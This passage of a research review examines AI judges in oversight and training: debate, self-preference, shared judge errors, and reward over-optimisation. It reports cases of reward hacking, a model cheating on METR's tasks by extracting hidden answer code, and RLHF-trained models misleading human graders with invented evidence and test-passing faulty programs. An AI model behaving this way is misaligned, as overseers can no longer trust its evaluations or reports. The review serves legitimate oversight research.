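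Shi and colleagues saw over-reliance even after taking steps to prevent it. They showed raters up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, with a short argument for each and no indication of which was Sonnet's top choice. Raters' overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without this help to 61.7% with it. But on the items that Sonnet got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. When Sonnet's top choice was wrong but the right answer was also on the list, raters rarely chose the right one. On one deception test, they did so only 11% of the time. This wasn't a controlled comparison, so differences between the groups may explain some of the fall in accuracy.

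Human accuracy by itself is therefore a bad measure of whether help is useful. In the example of 100 answers, suppose help raises the person's score from 70 to 75, but the person now corrects only four of the AI's mistakes instead of ten. The best possible combined score then falls from 90 to 84.

### Debate as help for a weaker judge

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Debate is meant to let a person or a weaker AI judge a stronger candidate, because a judge who couldn't find a flaw in an argument may still recognise it once the other side points it out.

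Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had models argue over two possible answers to a question, and swapped their positions to guard against an advantage from going first. The questions came from a reading test about short stories. Only the debaters could read the story, so the judge had to rely on what they quoted and argued. McAleese and colleagues summarise the main finding as a positive link between the debaters' persuasiveness and the judge's accuracy. The link could have been negative, since a persuasive model can also argue well for a wrong answer.

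Researchers often compare debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single model that argues for one answer. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that weaker AI judges did better with debate. However, the researchers admit that consultancy was probably easy to beat because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. It would be more convincing if judges did significantly better after a debate than when answering without the text or any help, but the results as a whole did not show this. The researchers remained optimistic, partly because they found some evidence that judges become more accurate as debaters become more capable.

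Debate seems to help mainly when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. Jain and colleagues draw this conclusion from earlier experiments, and their own test of debate fits it. They showed raters two sets of evidence and reasoning from the AI fact-checker, one arguing that a sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. The raters, who could search the web themselves, did no better than raters without help, whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong. They may have ignored the arguments. They didn't over-rely on the AI the way they had when they saw only one side. The debate was a single exchange in which neither side could answer the other, so the result is weak evidence about longer debates.

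*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that, outside experiments, someone deciding whether to accept an AI's answer is usually in the position of a judge in a consultancy, hearing only one model defend its own answer. In earlier experiments with human consultants, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. When a person asks a chatbot to justify its answer, there is no opponent to bring up such evidence.

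## Self-preference, and errors that judges share

Developers often grade a model's answers with the same model or a closely related one. The judge may favour an answer because the answer is its own, or pass a wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake. Switching to a different judge solves the first problem, but solves the second only if the new judge makes different mistakes.

### A model may be right to prefer its own answers

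In an influential study of self-preference, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had models judge news summaries. Its main finding, according to Chen, Wei and colleagues in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), was that the better a model was at recognising its own text, the more it preferred that text.

However, a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. If one model solves 90% of a set of maths problems and another solves 40%, the first model would usually choose its own answers even if it judged perfectly. Summaries have no answer key, so it is hard to tell this justified preference from bias.

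Chen and colleagues used questions with known answers: maths problems, multiple-choice questions about facts, and programming tasks that software tests could check. Each of eleven models judged its own answers against those of the same seven other models. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted contradictory verdicts as a tie. They then looked at the questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct.

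Most of the strong models' self-preference was justified. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to a maths problem, it was right 96.6% of the time, and Llama-3.3-70B was right 95.2% of the time. On facts and code, these two models were right between 81% and 89% of the time.

But when Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and the other model was right, it still chose its own answer on 86% of the maths problems and 73% of the factual questions. Both results can be true because a strong model is seldom the one that is wrong. Suppose only the judge is right on 95 questions and only the other model is right on five. If the judge chooses its own answer on 94 of the 95 and four of the five, it is right in 94 of the 98 cases where it prefers itself, but it has still chosen its own wrong answer 80% of the time. In the study, stronger models made fewer mistakes but were generally more likely to prefer their own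 answer when it was wrong.

Judges that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict chose their own wrong answers less often than judges that answered immediately, and models trained to reason at length chose them least often. The reduction was larger for maths and code than for factual questions. The long-reasoning judges were retrained versions of the ordinary models, so the retraining may explain some of the improvement.

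### A control for self-preference

A judge may choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right, not because it favours itself. A judge that decided by coin toss would vote for its own answer on about 50 of 100 questions. If its own answer were better on only 30 of them, it would seem to overrate itself by 20 points, even though authorship had no effect on its votes.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split this apparent bias into two parts:

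Bias = (1 − A) × W − A × (1 − B)

Here A is the share of questions on which the judge's own answer is better, W is how often it votes for its own answer when that answer is worse, and B is how often it does so when that answer is better. The first term is "unearned credit", the votes that wrongly go to the judge's own answer. The second is "unrecognised merit", the votes that wrongly go to its rival's answer. For the coin-tossing judge, the bias is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.20.

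The two parts can cancel out. If the coin-tossing judge's answer were better on half of the questions, its bias would be zero, but it would still give itself unearned credit on a quarter of them. Roytburg and colleagues therefore concentrate on unearned credit. They measure how much of it is due to self-preference by replacing the judge's answer with another model's:

1. Take a question on which the judge's answer is worse than a rival's, for example because the judge was wrong and the rival was right.
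2. Record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer.
3. Find a third model whose answer was also worse than the rival's, and put that answer in place of the judge's.
4. Record the probability that the judge votes for the third model's answer.
5. Subtract the second probability from the first.

If the judge votes for any bad answer as readily as for its own, the difference is zero. The researchers applied this control to four earlier experiments, including those of Panickssery and Chen. These are some of the results:

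| Judge | Task | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over votes for another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-3B** | Facts | 53.9% | 2.8 points |
| **Qwen2.5-72B** | Facts | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | Facts | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| **Qwen2.5-72B** | Maths | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | Maths | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
| **Qwen2.5-72B** | Code | 25.8% | 10.3 points |
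| **GPT-4** | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

(Qwen2.5-72B's 54.1% on maths differs from the 86% in Chen and colleagues' study partly because this study averages the probabilities behind the votes, while the earlier one counted final verdicts.)

On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The researchers attribute this part to the judges' uncertainty about which answer was better. Only about half of the earlier results remained statistically significant.

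The control also changed which judges looked most biased. On code, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own faulty programs less often than most of the 11 judges did. But it rarely voted for other models' faulty programs, so it had the largest excess.

The 89.6% is an average of percentage reductions, and a reduction exceeds 100% when the judge preferred other models' bad answers to its own. Capping these reductions at 100% would lower the average only to about 85%. More importantly, the average hides how much the judges differ. In the experiments where self-preference was still significant, about a quarter of it remained. On the factual questions, the excess rose with each increase in Qwen2.5 model size, from 2.8 points for the smallest model to 19.3 for the largest.

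A result that is no longer significant doesn't prove that the judge is fair. Strong models make few mistakes, so there is little to test them on. Qwen2.5-7B had an excess of 9.4 points on maths, but this was based on 29 questions and narrowly missed significance.

The control assumes that the two bad answers are equally bad, but the researchers know only that both were worse than the rival's. GPT-4's summaries, for example, were replaced with summaries from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, which GPT-4 may have preferred because they were better. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, then with only replacements from models of similar accuracy. Both versions supported the main result, though less precisely. The first is especially convincing because two answers that choose the same wrong option are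 about equally wrong.

The finding is only partly reassuring, because a judge that can't tell a wrong answer from a right one will still vote for wrong answers, including those from other models. If the judge is biased towards its own work, the developer can switch to a different judge of similar ability. But if the judge doesn't understand the question, the new one will probably fail too, and the developer needs a stronger judge or a reference answer.

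In Petrov and colleagues' study of olympiad proofs, o3-mini greatly inflated the marks for its own proofs, but it gave the average candidate almost as many points. Most of the inflation was therefore leniency towards bad proofs in general, and barring o3-mini from grading itself would have done little to reduce it.

Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the test of reasoning, with less encouraging results. Asking judges to reason step by step reduced the excess for some models but increased it for others, especially the Qwen models. Reasoning may help a judge find other models' mistakes more than its own, because the judge is likely to repeat the steps that misled it the first time. A judge that reasons could therefore make fewer errors overall and still favour itself. However, the researchers tested only ordinary models told to reason, not the long-reasoning models that did best in the earlier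 study.

### Some judges mark themselves down

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested self-preference on answers of roughly equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored all the answers out of ten, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other.

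Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones. Its self-preference score was the share of pairs in which it chose its own answer in both orders, minus a baseline, the share in which it chose a designated answer in both orders when neither answer was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, for a score of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3% of pairs, against a baseline of 42.2%, for a score of −0.229.

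Seventeen of the 20 models had a statistically significant bias. Eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured other models' answers. Self-preference was not clearly linked to the quality of a model's answers. Thirteen models could usually identify the better answer when the difference was large, but only three of them were close to neutral. Of the other ten, six clearly favoured themselves and four clearly favoured others.

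These results are compatible with the rise in self-preference with model size in the other two studies. Those studies measured what a judge does when its own answer is wrong, while this one measured which answer it prefers when both are acceptable. A judge could show little self-preference between acceptable answers and still favor its own wrong ones.

The measure has two weaknesses. First, GPT-5 and Gemini differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, so many of the "equal" pairs may not have been equal. Second, the baseline does not remove a judge's general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, although it was meant to. Each answer in a baseline pair takes a turn as the designated one, so a taste for one style raises and lowers the count equally. The baseline therefore mainly measures how consistent the judge is when the order changes. If LongCat likes a certain style in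 any writing and also writes in that style, it will appear to favour itself. Showing LongCat's answers to the other 19 judges would help to settle this, because they might like them just as much.

Yang and colleagues took four models that strongly favored their own answers and had them choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Taking the majority of those five choices reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5%. Asking the models to explain their reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

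### What an authorship label does

In the experiments so far, if the judge recognised its own work, it did so from the text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the judge is told who wrote the text.

To exclude writing style, one experiment had models choose ideas instead of writing. Ten models each picked 20 of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, 30 times. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. Although the selections contained no prose by any model, each model's choices were distinctive enough that a simple program could identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

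Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores on average, but this wasn't self-preference. For example, Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections far above the rest, and nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections far above the rest. The researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points, which is practically zero.

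In the second experiment, the prompt described each selection as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half of these labels were false. Judges scored the same selections 0.43 points higher when told the selections were their own. The actual author had no significant effect on the scores. Six judges raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 showed only the decrease.

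The effect was smaller when the judges reviewed research proposals. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale and also raised the novelty score, but it lowered the feasibility score.

Neither task has correct answers, and the researchers don't know whether labels have the same effect when a judge can check its verdict. Removing labels is still worth doing, since it has no downside. Hiding authorship is harder when a model revises its own draft, because the conversation usually shows who wrote the draft.

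### When the judge makes the candidate's mistakes

Hiding the author doesn't help if the judge believes the same wrong thing as the candidate. Suppose a candidate answers 100 questions and gets ten wrong. The judge would also get ten wrong, and it passes an answer only if it matches its own. To keep things simple, assume that whenever both are wrong they give the same wrong answer. The result depends on how many errors they share:

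| | One shared error, as expected by chance | Eight shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answers the judge rejects** | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| **Correct answers the judge rejects** | 9 of 90 | 2 of 90 |
| **Share of verdicts that are right** | 90% | 90% |

The two judges have the same overall accuracy, but the first has 90% specificity and is useful for oversight, while the second has 20% and is nearly useless. A developer can't tell them apart by measuring how well they answer questions, or even how accurately they grade overall. The same judge could also perform like the first when grading one candidate and like the second when grading another.

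This report's best evidence of shared errors comes from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026). The study compared three ordinary AI judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. All five graded the same essays, chatbot replies and other work, checking each piece against separate criteria for a total of 5,003 verdicts.

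Decision models mostly made the same mistakes as the ordinary judges, even though they don't reason in words before answering. On the errors about which Jev was most confident, 96.0% of the ordinary judges' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were unrelated. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. These figures cover only the most confident errors, and the overlap on the rest may be smaller. But a second judge would be most useful on confident errors, because the first gives no sign of doubt.

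An "error" here is a disagreement with human graders, who may be wrong or may follow rules missing from the judges' instructions. On six of the seven sets of work graded on a scale, Jev and all three ordinary judges gave lower average ratings than people did, possibly because they share a stricter interpretation of the criteria. On one set of conversations, the judges agreed with the human labels slightly better than the human raters agreed with each other. The study is therefore stronger evidence that judges resemble each other than that they are wrong.

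Rao and Callison-Burch also tried using a decision model first and passing its uncertain verdicts to an ordinary judge. This saved a lot of money, since the ordinary judges cost between 16 and 357 times as much. But it improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when they chose the cut-off for uncertainty after seeing the results. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated the errors.

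Two earlier studies suggest that the problem grows as models improve. According to Rao and Callison-Burch, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models and found that larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues likewise found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable.

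Some of this overlap may not be real. If the official answer to a question is wrong, every model that answers correctly appears to make the same mistake, and such questions account for more of the apparent errors as models improve. Hard questions can also have one especially tempting wrong answer, which people may choose too. Still, the trend is bad for oversight, because a better judge makes fewer mistakes, but the candidate may share a larger proportion of them.

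### How many judges is a panel worth?

People often compensate for unreliable judges by combining the verdicts of several. This works well when the judges' errors are independent. If five such judges are each right 80% of the time, a majority of them will be right 94% of the time.

When errors are correlated, extra judges add much less. Suppose each judge's score differs from the true score by a random error with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The average of n judges' scores then has an error variance of

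σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

With m independent judges, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.5, m is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8, so the panel carries less information than two independent judges. With three judges, m is already 1.5, so the other six add only 0.3. Adding more judges can never raise m above 1/ρ, which is 2 here. With a correlation of 0.1, nine judges are equivalent to five independent ones.

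The formula assumes that all judges are equally accurate and equally correlated. It applies to averages, so it is only a rough guide to majority votes. It also leaves out any bias that all judges share, which averaging can't remove.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how correlated AI judges' errors are. They first built juries by asking one model for its verdict several times, with some randomness. On a test where judges choose between two answers, one of them often deceptively attractive, the error correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

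The researchers also checked whether correlated errors explained the small gains. Predictions that assumed independent errors typically missed a jury's true accuracy by eight or nine percentage points, while those that used the measured correlation typically missed by less than one. For a jury of five with 80% individual accuracy and a correlation of 0.7, accounting for the correlation lowers the predicted accuracy from 94% to about 81%.

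A model can be expected to repeat itself, but the study's juries of different models also performed worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. All the jurors had the same prompt, which may have caused some of their shared mistakes. Shared mistakes also fit the earlier results from Singapore, where a majority vote of 14 judges barely improved the estimated scores, and from Rwanda, where the five AI judges agreed with each other much more than with the doctors.

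Panels still smooth out random variation, and other members can outvote a judge that favours its own answers. Rao and Callison-Burch cite work by Verga and colleagues (2024) in which juries of smaller judges from different companies reduced bias. To catch more errors, a developer should choose judges that make different mistakes, even if that means leaving out a slightly more accurate model. Finding such judges requires some questions with known answers, because agreement alone doesn't reveal shared mistakes.

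### Judges that argue with each other

Judges can also debate an answer. In the jury study, two judges gave separate verdicts and then responded to each other for up to three rounds.

The largest changes came from pairing a weak judge with a strong one. When Qwen3-1.7B debated GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 32 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict. Pairs from the same family and pairs of top judges gained between 0.5 and 5 points.

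Even the large gains may be partly an artefact. If the program couldn't read a judge's first verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A. A judge whose output became readable in a later round would then seem to have corrected its verdict. The researchers hadn't saved the original outputs, so they couldn't check how often this happened, and they don't treat the gains as evidence that discussion works.

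Another, simpler explanation for the gains is that the weak judge switched to the strong judge's verdicts. Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 reached 89.7% accuracy after debating, while GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0% on the same test.

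## What happens when models are selected or trained to satisfy an AI judge

Most of the answers discussed so far came from models that had not been optimised for the judge's score. But developers also use AI judges to pick the best of a model's drafts and to supply the reward in training. Both uses favour answers that score highly, including wrong answers that the judge marks as correct. A judge that does well on a test can therefore still work badly for selection or training.

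### Picking an answer that passes

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, much better than Claude Opus 5.5 managed on the solar-cell questions without the computed answers. It grades 10,000 answers to moderately hard questions, half of them right, and 10,000 answers to very hard questions, of which one in 100 is right:

| | Half are right | 1 in 100 is right |
|---|---|---|
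| **Right answers that pass** | 4,750 of 5,000 | 95 of 100 |
| **Wrong answers that pass** | 500 of 5,000 | 990 of 9,900 |
| **Share of passed answers that are right** | 90% | 9% |

The judge is equally good in both cases, but wrong answers to the very hard questions are so common that the tenth of them it passes far outnumber the right answers. If a developer keeps generating drafts until one passes, that draft will be wrong about ten times out of eleven. Generating more drafts doesn't help, because each one that passes has the same chance of being right, about one in eleven.

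A second check would help if its errors were independent of the first check's errors. It would pass about 90 of the 95 right answers and 99 of the 990 wrong ones, raising the share of right answers to 48%. A second check would help much less if the judge repeated its own mistakes, as the Qwen3 judges mostly did.

### How training finds the judge's mistakes

In reinforcement learning, the candidate writes several answers to a question, the judge scores them, and the training program adjusts the candidate to make high-scoring answers more likely. A training run repeats this adjustment, called a step, hundreds or thousands of times. As training proceeds, the candidate's wrong answers are increasingly of the kinds that the judge passes, so the specificity measured before training no longer applies.

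How much harm this does depends on whether the judge's errors are predictable. If the judge in the example errs at random, a right answer gets an average reward of 0.95 and a wrong one 0.10. Training still favours right answers, though the model learns more slowly. But suppose the 10% of wrong answers that pass are those with a particular feature, such as a tidy summary, and that wrong answers with this feature always pass. They get a reward of 1, slightly more than the average right answer. The feature is also easier to learn than answering correctly, because it works on every question, while a right answer has to be worked out each time. The two judges would get identical results on an ordinary test.

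*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. In these terms, reward hacking means that training raises the bias while true quality stays flat or falls.

### The over-optimisation curve

Researchers had often seen this effect but had not measured it carefully, because doing so takes a huge number of human verdicts. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a large reward model and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against a proxy, either by choosing the best of n answers or by reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy and gold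 scores.

The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

Best of n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in the gold score, and d measures how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. With best-of-n selection, quality peaks at d = α/2β, and the whole gain is lost by twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the gain is lost at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they extended n to 60,000.

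Proxies that were larger or trained on more data could be optimised against further before results got worse. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point did not measurably change the best trade-off and had much the same effect as stopping training early.

Random error alone can't produce this fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent noise, then under fairly mild assumptions optimisation would still raise the gold score, though by less than the proxy score. For quality to fall, the proxy has to become less accurate as answers become more unusual. In their example, longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, so it keeps rewarding length after the extra words stop helping.

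The gold scores are a model's estimate of human preference, so the experiment doesn't measure correctness. However, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites work that found the same rise-and-fall curve in a training method with no separate reward model.

### Rubrics as rewards

Newer experiments give the AI judge a rubric for each question, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge considers met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. For ground truth, they used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which took no part in training. Every 25 steps, they counted the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit but all three panel members rejected.

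| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreement with the panel before training (medical, science)** | 83%, 76% | 92%, 92% |
| **New medical credits that the panel rejected** | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| **New science credits that the panel rejected** | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| **Medical candidate's score on HealthBench** | Peaked at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450 | Still rising at the end |

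In the test before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria. By the end of training, most of the criteria it newly credited were wrongly credited. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second covers only newly credited criteria, but a developer who had seen only the first would have been badly misled. The most common mistake, about a third of the total, was to credit a response that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but about a seventh as often.

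The strong judge's results are encouraging, but they show only how well it applied the rubric. When the panel used the rubric to compare the medical model trained under the strong judge with the untrained model, it preferred the trained one on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same kinds of frontier judge preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something and only about 9% was for getting facts right or leaving things out, so adding material was a good way to raise the score. A more accurate judge can't fix this, because the missing criteria aren't in the rubric.

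Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar divergence in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and every 20 steps both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its answers to questions it had not been trained on. They treated the grades from Sonnet, which cost 20 times as much, as correct. On medical questions, the two scores rose together until about step 240, when Sonnet's peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, Sonnet's score had fallen to about 28%, while GPT-4o-mini's had climbed to 72%. On science questions, Sonnet's score peaked near step 200 and then fell by 21.5 points, to about 46%. By then the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one ran to the length limit.

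Sonnet may be a harsher judge, but constant harshness would lower its whole curve without making it turn downwards. Yang and colleagues can't fully rule out that Sonnet's errors changed as the answers did. The medical decline is small and comes from a single run, though smaller Qwen3 models also declined. Both studies use another AI judge's opinion as the truth, and since AI judges share errors, the real gap may be larger than the measured one.

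### Training with the answer key, and without one

Giving the judge a reference answer makes it harder to exploit, but not impossible. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a model on maths problems with known answers. A program first compared each final answer with the reference. Such programs rejected about 14% of correct answers because they were written differently, so a small language model rechecked the rejected answers. Using an off-the-shelf model for this second check raised the trained model's average score on maths tests from 55.0 to 57.3.

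The researchers then trained the checker itself to be more accurate. On a fixed set of answers that the program had rejected, its sensitivity rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of the answers it passed that were correct rose from 68% to 73%. But it was a worse source of reward, and the candidate's best score was only 55.6. To check the rewards, the researchers had GPT-4o, whose verdicts agreed with human ones at a kappa of 0.93, regrade the training answers. Comparing the rewards with GPT-4o's grades showed that some checkers with higher test accuracy were easier to exploit in training. AI judges have even passed answers with no content as correct. A checker that gave only a verdict, with no written reasoning, showed no sign of exploitation in one training run.

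Some developers train a model without a judge or an answer key by rewarding it for agreeing with itself. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 answers to each problem, treated the most common final answer as correct, and rewarded every answer that matched it. They then measured the model's actual accuracy on separate competition problems with known answers.

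This worked well at first. On two of the three training sets, the model's best accuracy roughly matched that of a model trained on the true answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed just as the reward jumped. The model had begun to produce near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which earns the maximum reward because all 32 of its answers to a problem agree.

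*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that reached the correct answers to two science questions in its working, 68.4 grams of sugar for one and a formula for the speed of a wheel for the other. It then gave "0" as its final answer to both and received full reward.

Even without such a collapse, training on majority votes can only strengthen what the model already tends to say. If the model gives one wrong answer 45% of the time and the right answer 35% of the time, training will push it towards the wrong one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a general version of this. Checking the votes against a rephrased version of the question seems to help. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), this kept the votes' accuracy stable on three models where the accuracy of plain majority voting fell sharply. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), the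 question of when training without labels works is unsettled.

In coding, a judge that passes nearly all the correct programs isn't necessarily a good source of rewards. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compared AI judges' verdicts on short programs with the results of running tests, which can also be faulty. One smaller judge passed a slightly larger share of the correct programs than the alternative but also passed more wrong ones, and its rewards were less useful. The comparison doesn't establish whether passing wrong programs or failing correct ones made the rewards less useful.

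### Three scores for one model

Exploitation can also spoil an evaluation after training. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks. METR reports a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by METR's definition, which covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using forbidden strategies. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

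| How METR treated the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **As failure (METR's standard method)** | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| **Left out of the data** | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| **As success** | over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in each row. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Based on other evidence, it believed the model was not much more capable than its rivals.

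METR doesn't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often. Training on automatic rewards is a plausible cause, but the wording of the prompts and tasks may also have contributed. The lower figures would be too high if METR missed some of the cheating. METR adds that it would not necessarily be reassured if a future model misbehaved less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. It is therefore glad that OpenAI doesn't train its models against their written reasoning, since such training would reward them for hiding their intentions.

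### People can be fooled too

Human graders may have the same weakness. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training on human feedback makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and the researchers compared these verdicts with known answers and full sets of software tests.

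Training raised human approval of the models' answers by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed the share that were correct. On the reading questions, people accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% after training with a reward model that imitated human verdicts on the same kind of task. For programs, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 18.3 points. The models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed every test the graders thought of.

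The time limits were tight and the models were small, so more careful graders might have done better. But the models learned tricks that worked on people even though people never supplied the reward directly. The reading models were trained against an imitation of human judgement, and the programming model against the two simplest software tests for each problem. So a developer who trains a model against an AI judge and then has people check a sample can't assume those people will be as accurate as they were before the model was trained.

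Replacing the AI judge with people is rarely practical. Shafayat and colleagues generated 512 answers per training step, or over 300,000 in 600 steps. Grading them all at the $9.17 per answer that the Rwandan doctors received would cost about $2.8 million. Most training on human feedback therefore uses a model that imitates human judgements, and this model can be over-optimised like any other judge.

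### Retraining the judge, or keeping one back

If a candidate has learned to exploit a judge, the developer could collect fresh verdicts on its new answers and retrain the judge. Gao and colleagues calculated what this should achieve. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new proxy for each round. If α and β stay the same, the gains add up to

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k),

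which is βd log k more than a single round would give. This is a projection that they didn't test, and they expected it to break down if the rounds became too short. Retraining also costs more labels each time, from people or some other source of truth.

None of the rubric experiments above retrained the judge while the candidate was training. The closest test is the self-voting experiment, where the standard kept changing because each new majority came from the latest version of the model, which made training less stable. When Shafayat and colleagues instead fixed the labels in advance using the original model's votes, training was much steadier and the model performed about as well. Updating a judge presumably helps only if the update adds information that the candidate hasn't already distorted.

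Another option is to start with a better judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained judges to reason by imitating a stronger "gold-standard" judge. Candidates trained against these judges scored well with the gold-standard judge, while candidates trained against judges that didn't reason did not, even when those judges had the gold-standard judge's rubrics. However, because the gold-standard judge had also taught the reasoning judges, it could have passed on its biases to them and then given candidates higher scores for catering to those biases.

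Researchers have also tried to make the reward harder to exploit. Yang and colleagues removed a random 30 to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step, so that no single trick would always raise it. On science questions, the stronger judge's score still fell from its peak, but by 16 to 18 points instead of 21.5. The advantage lasted for two full passes through the training questions, so the method did more than briefly delay the decline. Compared with training on all the criteria, the peak score was about the same on medical questions and about two points higher on science questions. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training begins.

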